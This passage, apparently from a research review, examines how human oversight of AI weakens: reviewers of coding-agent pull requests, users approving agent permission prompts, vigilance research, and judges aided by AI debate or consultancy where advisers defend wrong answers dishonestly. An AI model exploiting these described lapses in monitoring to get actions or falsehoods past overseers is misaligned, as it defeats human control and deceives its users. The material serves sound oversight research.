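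In the full group of repeat reviewers, only the rise for Copilot was clearly different from zero (9.1 points, 95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). Copilot's coding agent entered public preview on 19 May 2025 and the data end on 1 August, so most of its reviewers had probably known it for less than eleven weeks. The new product could easily have improved in that time.

Yu and colleagues also looked at code written by people in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than human ones (30.7% against 37.8%). By July, the approval rate for agents had risen to 41.7%. The rate for humans fell to 29.1% in June and 22.2% in July, though July had only 207 reviews of human code. Reviewers had evidently not become more lenient about everything, but the same pattern would be expected if agents improved and people did not.

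The monthly comparison has other weaknesses. According to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), data collection began in December 2024 for Devin but only in mid-May for Codex, so the January and July figures cover different mixtures of agents. Programmers may also have started giving agents the easy work and keeping the harder changes for themselves, which would lower approval rates for human-written code.

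In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 pull requests from AIDev's human sample because bots or AI agents had created them, leaving 5,574. Yu and colleagues used 6,618, exactly the total before the removal, so their human group apparently included the mislabelled pull requests. The mislabelling would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so it probably hid part of the difference between them.

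### Better code or weaker review

All four controls leave out the quality of the code. Suppose, for simplicity, that reviewers either approve or object. If a share b of the changes is faulty, and reviewers have a catch rate h and a false-alarm rate f, then

approval rate = 1 − f − b(h − f)

GitHub's records supply the left-hand side, but three unknown quantities determine it. The hypothetical figures below, for 1,000 pull requests, show why this matters.

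| | At first | Later, if agents improve | Later, if reviewers get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes submitted | 400 | 250 | 400 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 70% | 47.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Approvals | 660 | 750 | 750 |
| Objections | 340 | 250 | 250 |
| Faulty changes approved | 120 | 75 | 210 |

Approvals rise by the same amount whether agents improve or reviewers get worse, but the number of faulty changes that get through falls by over a third when agents improve and rises by 75% when reviewers get worse.

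Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for their findings: reviewers may have come to trust the agents for good reason, had too much to review, or become habituated and stopped looking closely. They favour habituation, made worse by a growing workload, mainly because of changes in how much reviewers commented. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but still inspect each change as thoroughly as before. Instead, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). Those whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while reviewers with stable approval rates wrote about as many as before.

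This argument is weaker than it looks because a comment usually records a problem that the reviewer found, not the effort spent looking. Better code would give reviewers less to comment on. In the hypothetical example, objections fall by 26% whether the agents improve or the reviewers get worse. Part of the correlation also comes from the review process itself, since reviewers have to explain the changes they request but can approve code without comment. If agents do make fewer mistakes, a sensible reviewer with limited time would inspect their work less, so even a proven drop in effort would not show that the trust was misplaced.

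Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier study, reanalyzed its data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. They found no sign of the shorter or vaguer comments that skimming might produce. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. Comments also stayed about as likely to mention specific pieces of code or to ask for an action. A language model's numerical summaries of the text showed each reviewer's comments drifting away from their own earlier ones, but not in any common direction. Some drift is to be expected as projects move on to new work.

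The stable wording means that one possible sign of habituation is absent. It doesn't show that reviewers stayed careful, since someone who reads only half of a change can comment just as precisely on that half. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* names the rate of defects found after code is merged (added to the project) as the cleanest test, but AIDev doesn't include that rate.

Reviewers also use comments to tell agents what to do. In projects with pull requests from both humans and agents, Duma and colleagues classified 26% of human comments in the discussion of agents' pull requests as instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix this test", compared with under 2% for human pull requests. These were general comments, not the inline ones that Yu and colleagues counted, but inline comments can also contain instructions. A reviewer who has learned to give clearer instructions at the start will need to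 give fewer later.

The data may also miss the programmers who habituated most, because the approval figures exclude anyone who starts merging agents' code without any review. Only 24.2% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev's detailed subset received a formal review, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026).

### The effect of a growing workload

The best evidence on workload comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number of pull requests roughly tripled from early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

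The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. A fixed amount of time for careful reviewing would produce this pattern even if reviewers were as willing as before to look closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents.

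He and colleagues did not find that the thinner review had let more bad code through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier.

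These measures exclude bugs that nobody has noticed and don't link fixes to the lines that needed them. The company had also expanded automated review from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, so software may have caught bugs that people missed. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a moderate decline could have gone undetected.

A heavy workload is consistent with the longer waits in *Habituation at the Gate*, but Yu and colleagues did not measure how much each person had to review. Workload and habituation could also reinforce each other if people who start approving silently to clear a backlog continue after it is gone. A project could separate the two effects by shortening the queues of randomly chosen reviewers. If workload is the cause, those reviewers should soon check code more closely again.

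Asking reviewers about their standards is unlikely to show whether they get better or worse at judging AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence to approve AI-written code than human-written code. They may well do so, but people can also believe in a strict standard and apply it less often over time.

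### What a decisive study would need

No published study appears to link reviewers' growing experience with agents to the defects they miss in agents' code. The most obvious source of evidence is records of defects found after a change was approved. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, by Kononenko and colleagues, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that reviewers approved. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) traces the fixes that followed agents' merged pull requests. A researcher could combine such records with the number of agents' changes each reviewer had seen before approving.

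In the hypothetical example, the share of approved changes that are faulty starts at 18%. It falls to 10% if agents improve and rises to 28% if reviewers get worse. If both happen, with 250 faulty changes and a catch rate of 47.5%, about 16% of approved changes are faulty, so the record looks better than at the start even though the reviewers have become much worse. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) has a similar ambiguity. Merged pull requests from agents were slightly less likely than those from humans to contain a change that later led to a bug, but either good agents or careful reviewers could explain that.

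If a project randomly assigned each new pull request to either a reviewer experienced with agents' code or one new to it, both groups would receive equally good code on average. Any difference in later defects per pull request submitted would then come from the reviewers. The experienced reviewers should not have written the agent's instructions, and both groups should have equal workloads.

Studies that plant faults measure the catch rate more directly. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a program's result has a required property. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6. They felt about equally confident in both cases. Each person judged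 only ten items, partly because attention began to slip after ten in a pilot, so the experiment doesn't show how months of practice would affect their judgment.

How well reviewers know the code also matters. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants found 88.5% of planted faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model and 66.9% in code they had never seen. A programmer who moves from writing code with an AI to reviewing finished pull requests could therefore miss more faults without habituation. Studies of repeated exposure also need to hold code complexity constant. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, while labelling the code as written by a human or an AI made no detectable difference.

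A good version of the study would insert faulty and sound changes into reviewers' ordinary work at random points over several months, and automatically block the planted faults from being merged. It would need the sound changes to show whether reviewers had become better at finding faults or only more likely to object. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50%, it would need newcomers and veterans to judge about 93 faulty changes per group, or more if the same people judged several. A large company could collect that many judgments in a few weeks, but its newcomers would take longer to become veterans.

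## Users approving an AI agent's actions one by one

Before a coding agent submits a pull request, it edits files, runs programs and fetches material from the internet, often on the user's own machine. Rejecting the pull request may not restore a deleted folder, so many coding agents ask for the user's approval before they act. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

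Permission prompts often give users little information about the action they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) adds that a command doesn't show users what will happen to their files, and that a single session can produce hundreds of prompts.

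Permission prompts are better than code reviews for studying the effects of repeated exposure. A user may answer 50 prompts in one sitting, and a researcher can plant one that requests a dangerous action to see whether the user refuses it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command could not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 12% and 16%. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

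Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks the ones it judges risky. The classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, and Anthropic made auto mode the default for most plans. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that people tire of approving actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Cursor, which makes a rival tool, has also introduced automatic review.

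The company's interest doesn't make the result wrong, and the classifier's block rate supports it. That rate stayed the same however long the session had lasted, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise than the early ones. The test environment is a bigger concern, because testers who were not working on their own projects had less to lose than ordinary users. However, people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual.

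The evidence that testers caught less as the session went on is weaker than the evidence that they caught little overall. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random. Even random placement would not make the two groups alike, because the number of prompts people answer depends partly on how they work. In a session of fixed length, someone who reads every prompt answers fewer, so the group that reached 50 prompts may have included more people who never read them.

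Selection probably explains at most part of the fall in refusals. Suppose half the testers are careful and refuse 34% of dangerous commands, while the other half approve everything, so the overall refusal rate early in the session is 17%. If nobody changes, the rate can fall to 5% only if careful testers make up about 15% of those who reach 50 prompts. Careful testers would have to be much less likely than the others to get that far.

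Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers reached 50 prompts. If the refusal rate was 17% or lower at every stage, the overall rate of 13.6% means that at most about 300 testers saw that many prompts. With 100 testers, a 5% rate would mean five refusals and a confidence interval from about 2% to 11%, still clearly below 17%. With 40 testers, the upper end of the interval would be about 17%. A better experiment would randomly assign people to see the command at, say, the fifth or sixtieth prompt, and have everyone continue to the sixtieth.

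### What refusals of safe commands would reveal

Anthropic published the testers' catch rate but not their false-alarm rate, the share of safe commands they refused. *Beyond detection rate* criticises much research on sustained attention for relying on the catch rate alone.

Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of permission prompts. Nearly all of the prompts are presumably for safe commands, so 3% is a reasonable guess at the testers' false-alarm rate early in the session. The hypothetical figures below show three ways the catch rate could then have fallen to 5%.

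| | Early | Late, same false-alarm rate | Late, lower false-alarm rate | Late, seven prompts in ten unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused | 17% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Safe commands refused | 3% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

If testers still refused 3% of safe commands, they had almost lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused only 0.5% of safe commands, they could still tell the two apart as well as before, but their threshold for refusing had risen. If they approved seven prompts in ten without reading them and judged the rest as before, refusals of safe and dangerous commands would both have fallen by 70%. The time testers spent on each prompt would help distinguish a higher threshold from approval without reading, because people who have stopped reading usually answer very quickly.

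The explanations call for different remedies. Clearer prompts would help people who read them but can't see the danger, but not people who don't read them. In an experiment on approval screens, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the relevant evidence at all. It also warns that an interface hasn't succeeded if it just makes people reject everything.

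One experiment that does report both kinds of error found much better performance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, for example by buying a lounge pass during an airport trip. Participants blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, a d′ of about 1.8. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

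Yan's participants had plain-language descriptions and far more practice at rejecting actions, since more than a third of the actions were unnecessary. Having fewer prompts did not make people stricter. In another group of 44 people, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions automatically, so participants saw only ten prompts, including all seven unnecessary actions. They approved 46.1% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. Ten prompts may be too few for people to notice how common unnecessary actions are, and the exercise was too short to produce much fatigue.

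scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or denied commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Players became less likely to miss threats over the first few commands and more likely to miss them towards the end of a play. A play averaged about ten decisions, so the late rise may be due more to players hurrying to beat the clock than to habituation.

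### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, but reject 39% of the plans it sometimes presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

This figure, like the rising approval rate that Yu and colleagues found in code review, is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the commands may have deserved approval. Users also have different reasons for rejecting plans. They may reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way, but they seldom prefer one harmless command to another. The 39% shows that users are willing to say no to the agent, but it doesn't show how many of the commands they approved should have been refused.

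The 97% approval rate also excludes prompts that users have chosen not to see. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). If users mostly silence routine requests, the remaining prompts should be less routine, and approving 97% of them is more worrying. Another possibility is that impatient users silence everything, which would leave more careful users answering prompts. The published totals don't show which is the case.

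### Whether experienced users oversee less or differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how behaviour varies with experience among people who joined Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

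Anthropic concludes that experienced users oversee the agent differently and are not necessarily giving up oversight. New users check each action before the agent takes it, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Simple arithmetic suggests that this change of method can't easily explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose that the two kinds of session have equally many turns, and that the interruption rate within each kind never changes. Going from 20% to 40% automatic approval would then raise the overall rate from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others:

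0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A gap that wide is possible, but something else probably changed too. Experienced users may watch the agent more closely. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also give it harder tasks that need more guidance. The company adds that manual approval was the default for new users, so some of those who switched to automatic approval may just have found the setting they had wanted from the start.

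The users with 750 sessions also used the agent unusually often. They had joined no more than five months before Anthropic published the data, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from their first week. Following the same users from their tenth session to their 750th would show whether their willingness changed.

Users seem to interrupt agents more to steer them than to guard against harm. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they needed (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but none of these common reasons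 was specifically about stopping a dangerous action.

Interrupting is also a poor substitute for approval when an action takes effect at once, because the user has to notice the problem while the agent is working. That is feasible for most turns, since the median is about 45 seconds, but much harder in the longest turns, when agents worked for 45 minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they oversee agents. About 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents, and 40% said they let them run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both, so some presumably watch closely on one task and leave the agent alone on another.

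Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The decline may be a sensible response to a better agent. It also shows that more experience doesn't always bring more intervention.

The interruption data are good evidence that experienced users as a group have not stopped paying attention. But Anthropic counted interventions and not the harmful actions users missed, so the data don't show whether these users catch as many as they would by approving each action. Researchers could measure the catch rate in automatic sessions by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous action and counting how many users stop it.

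### Why long runs of safe actions may weaken scrutiny

Psychologists had reason to expect a decline long before coding agents existed. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes experiments, published by Norman Mackworth in 1948, in which people watched a clock-like dial for occasional double steps of its hand. They detected fewer double steps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. A notice telling users to read prompts carefully may therefore achieve little.

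Researchers still disagree about whether people monitoring for signals become less able to detect them over time (lower sensitivity) or less willing to report them (a higher threshold). In 1979, Raja Parasuraman played people 15 or 30 sounds a minute over three 15-minute blocks. Some listeners had to detect a tone hidden in a burst of noise, while others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, which suggests a higher threshold. Sensitivity fell only at the faster rate, and only for the listeners judging loudness, who had to compare each tone with their memory of earlier ones.

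Permission prompts arrive slowly enough that, on Parasuraman's account, users should mostly become readier to approve without getting worse at recognising danger. One programmer complained to Salerno and colleagues about having to click something every ten seconds, which is six prompts a minute.

A later analysis by See and colleagues casts doubt on this. It combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, with an average effect size of 0.71. Slower tasks showed losses too. More recent work has challenged this conclusion. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that people save effort by demanding stronger evidence, and that this accounts for much of the decline. Klein and Feltmate point out that false alarms are so rare in many of these studies that researchers can't estimate sensitivity well. People may also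 stop looking for a while, which in the data resembles a higher threshold and lower sensitivity. A user who clicks "approve" while thinking about something else would produce the same pattern.

People should also miss more dangerous commands when those commands are rare, however long they have been working. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among perhaps dozens of safe ones, while a third of the commands in the browser game were threats. The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, and the players missed about a third. This difference is in the expected direction, but the players also knew they were looking for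 threats.

Feedback seems to be necessary for at least part of this effect. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the effect disappeared when people did not learn whether they were right. Without feedback, people looking for road hazards or cancerous blood cells did not become more reluctant to report them when they were rare. In some sorting tasks the effect reversed, and people increasingly counted borderline items as examples of the rare category.

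These exceptions may not apply to permission prompts. Although the prompts come without formal feedback, users get informal feedback each time they approve a command and nothing bad seems to happen. After dozens of such approvals, they could conclude that approving is nearly always right.

Repeating the same answer can also become a physical habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who keep reporting "no target" sometimes start giving that response too quickly. Caruso and colleagues mention evidence that forcing people to wait before they answer can reduce the shift in threshold. A delay before every permission prompt would annoy users, but a product could reserve it for actions they cannot undo.

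### Complacency and users' own accounts

People can also stop checking a machine because it has been reliable. Automation researchers call this complacency. It differs from tiredness because it depends on the machine's past performance. A long run of good results may make a user complacent even when well rested, and a single failure may make even a tired user look more closely.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. One had checked the system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew they were not checking and saw it as a discipline problem. A third noticed they had stopped checking only when an AI cited an article that did not exist, and then began verifying things again.

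About 34% of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions about permissions said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions until the requests began to look alike, and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." But 77% of the survey respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, so people may be saving their attention for the requests that matter. However, these are volunteers' self-reports, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands even though the commands were clearly dangerous.

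Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each round of three tasks included one where the agent wrote correct code, one where its code visibly failed a check, and one where its code passed the available checks but had a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence four or five out of five.

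Failures seemed to make people more careful only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task the agent had done correctly came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. This looks like complacency returning after a single success, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Across all task orders, participants did about equally well whether the hidden defect came before or after the visible failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that complacency returns quickly, but say a larger study is needed.

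Seeing their results between the two rounds may have had a more lasting effect on participants. After they learned how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They made additional checks about as often as before (in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect more often, in 54% of cases, up from 31%. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had got right made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Everyone received their results, so the improvement could also have come from practice with the tasks.

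People who often used AI agents were no better at finding the hidden defects than people who rarely did. Skill in the programming language was a better predictor. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The pattern makes sense, because a user can learn to work smoothly with an agent without learning enough about code to notice its mistakes.

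## Judges who get an AI's help

Overseers can't spot some faults, however carefully they look, because they lack the knowledge. A common response is to give them a second AI system that finds evidence, explains an answer or argues about it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of how people can check systems that know more than they do. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) expect subtle mistakes and selective use of evidence to become harder to spot as models improve, so the need for help should grow.

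An overseer can judge more accurately with an AI's help and still become worse at judging without it. Wang and Baiocchi call this change in unaided ability the skilling effect. It matters even if the overseer always has the help, because they still have to notice when the AI is wrong.

### A month of discussing the news with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, measured both changes in the same people. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain, 67 of whom passed the attention checks and completed all three sessions, held two weeks apart. In each session, participants saw four headlines with pictures, two real and two AI-generated, and judged whether each was real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that used GPT-4o and web search, and judged them again. Finally,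 they judged at least four new items alone.

The chatbot tried to talk participants out of wrong answers and confirmed right ones. The researchers had first tested it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so the advice participants received was almost always right. Participants changed their answer in 81% of the conversations they started with a wrong one, and kept it in 99% of those they started with a right one. Given the average gain, these rates imply that accuracy rose from about 73% to about 94%.

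| Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, against before it (all sessions) | +21.3 |
| Alone, before the chatbot: week 4 against week 0 | −6.8 |
| Alone, after the chatbot: week 4 against week 0 | −15.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the first and last figures as percentages, but its results section gives them in percentage points. MIT Media Lab's summary, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, also gives the gain in percentage points. A fall of 15.3 points from 75% would leave a person at about 60%, not 64%.

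Nearly all of the last decline came from fake items. Accuracy on them fell by about 13 points from each session to the next, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If participants had only become more reluctant to call items fake, they should also have mistaken fewer real items for fakes, so they had probably also become somewhat worse at telling the two apart.

Nobody seemed to learn much, which is surprising because each conversation gave participants the right answer and reasons for it. The Czech readers improved within 20 pairs when their only feedback was the correct labels. Participants may have learned little because the chatbot often settled a question by searching the web, and knowing that no newspaper reported one event doesn't help with judging the next headline. One participant said of checking other sources, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive."

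### Why the decline is hard to interpret

The study had no control group that judged the news for a month without a chatbot, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. Such a group might have declined too, from boredom with a familiar task. Tiredness within a session could explain the result only if it grew stronger from one session to the next, since the final items came at the end of the first session as well as the last. The study also used only 49 items across all its sessions, so a few difficult fakes in the last session could have lowered the scores.

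If people had lost a skill for good, they should have done worse unaided at the start of the next session, before they spoke to the chatbot. Their performance then was 6.8 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop in unaided performance after the conversations reflects short-term dependence or fatigue, from which people partly recovered between sessions.

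Even that may be too strong. The two drops differ by 8.5 points, but the reported statistics imply a standard error of about six points for that difference if the two estimates are roughly independent, so chance could easily produce it. The safest reading is that a month with the chatbot didn't make people better judges and that they probably became somewhat worse, for reasons the study can't identify.

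Some ways of helping may be less harmful than others. The researchers used a language model to sort the conversations by 21 strategies and compared these with accuracy on fake items. Participants did better alone afterwards when the chatbot had asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29), although such questions went with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation. MIT Media Lab calls this a key pattern and recommends systems that guide people through the reasoning. But with up to 21 strategies and three measures of accuracy, about three correlations could pass the usual significance test by chance. The researchers also didn't randomly assign the chatbot to ask questions or give answers, though that experiment would be simple to run.

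Participants' accounts don't reliably show what they learned. About 27% doubted at first that the AI could teach them and said at the end that it had, while the group's unaided accuracy was falling. The categories are also loose, since the researchers use the same two answers from one participant to illustrate both "growing skeptics" and "dependency developers".

### Doctors working without their AI

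How well doctors perform without AI matters more than how well people do on a news quiz. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI was lower after their clinics introduced AI than before. Rani and colleagues cite a finding of this kind as a parallel to their own.

The comparison was observational, so it can't establish that using AI caused the fall. Detection rates are ambiguous, like approval rates in code review. A lower rate could mean that doctors had become less skilled or less attentive, or that the patients examined without AI were healthier than before. Heavier workloads could also have made doctors less thorough, whether or not they used AI. Comparing the same period at clinics that had not introduced AI would help rule out some of these explanations. Randomly assigning when doctors gain and lose the AI, as Wang and Baiocchi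 propose, would help rule out more.

### One adviser or two

A judge can also get help from advisers who argue for particular answers. In consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Experimenters usually make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. In debate, two advisers defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments. Proponents of debate hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend.

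Michael and colleagues tested both with 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the advisers had read and the judges had not. Advisers could show the judge short passages from the story, and the software marked these passages as genuine. Judges gave a probability for each answer and decided when to stop. Each extra round lowered their score slightly, and confident mistakes lowered it a lot.

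Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people. Many errors in consultancy arose because the judge never got a dishonest adviser to reveal the decisive passage, which an opponent in a debate would have had a reason to quote. When GPT-4 played the advisers, judges did no better in debates (78%) than in consultancies (80%). GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers, and judges could often tell.

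In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question with stronger AI advisers and 21 paid judges, and this time debate helped. Judges who answered without an adviser were right 60% of the time.

The judges in both experiments hadn't read the story, so they began with almost no opinion about the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had strong opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about it and 34 with sceptical ones, and had GPT-4o argue about claims that experts had checked against scientific papers.

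| Experiment | Advisers | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, stories | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, stories | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, stories | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | GPT-4o | 70.1% | 60.0% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges also answered before they heard any argument, so the effect of help can be measured directly. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy (a single adviser), from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views did worst with consultancy, falling from about 63% to 56%. Those with sceptical views gained five points from consultancy and seven from debate, and the difference in their final accuracy between the two formats could have been due to chance.

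Consultancy also left judges much too confident. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a person who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies, in which they talked to one adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always claimed 50% confidence.

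### Whether judges improve from one debate to the next

These three debate studies show that judges do better with one kind of help than another, but none reports that judges got better with practice.

Michael and colleagues gave their judges good conditions for learning. After every session, the judges saw the right answer and wrote down why they thought they had succeeded or failed. The group also met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. The sessions took place over about six months, but the researchers did not report accuracy by month or by the number of sessions a judge had completed.

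The order of the work also complicates their main comparison, because debates between people began in February 2023 and consultancies began only in June. By then the judges had more practice overall, which may have helped them in consultancy, but they were new to that format, which may have hurt them. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for who was judging (p = 0.049), but they did not account for how experienced each judge was at the time.

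The notes from the group's meetings show what judges believed they were learning. One tip for dealing with human advisers was to argue for the opposite answer and make the adviser disprove it, which should work on many opponents. Other tips were specific to GPT-4. Judges learned to ask it about the other answer, because its replies often revealed its dishonesty, and to distrust arguments with few quotations. These are surface cues of one model's dishonesty, so a judge who relied on them could be misled by a model that lies more fluently, much as Annotator 3 was misled when o1-Pro began to write informally.

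In Khan and colleagues' study, judges completed seven batches of questions over five weeks, then a final set of 47 questions over four more weeks. After the initial training, nobody told them which answers were right, "to reduce learning effects". Their accuracy in debates where they asked no questions stayed between 86% and 92% across the experiments. This is good evidence that boredom did not make accuracy collapse, but the researchers changed the questions, prompts and AI advisers between batches, which could have hidden a modest improvement or decline. Judges also had little room to improve, since people who had read the stories scored about 89% on a similar set of questions.

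In the COVID-19 experiment, the average judge completed about nine debates and seven consultancies, and the main results combine them all. A researcher with the session records could compare early sessions with late ones without collecting new data, provided the claims came in random order. Recorded debates would make good anchor items, because new and experienced judges could read the same arguments.

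### Agreeing with the AI can look like judging it

Good results with help may come from a strategy that involves no checking. Suppose an AI is right about 75% of questions, and an overseer knows the answer to one question in five. The overseer answers those and accepts the AI's answer to everything else. If the AI is equally reliable on both kinds of question, the pair is right

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%

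of the time, which is better than either alone. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives 96%. The pair's lead over the AI has shrunk from five points to one, and the overseer has never examined an answer.

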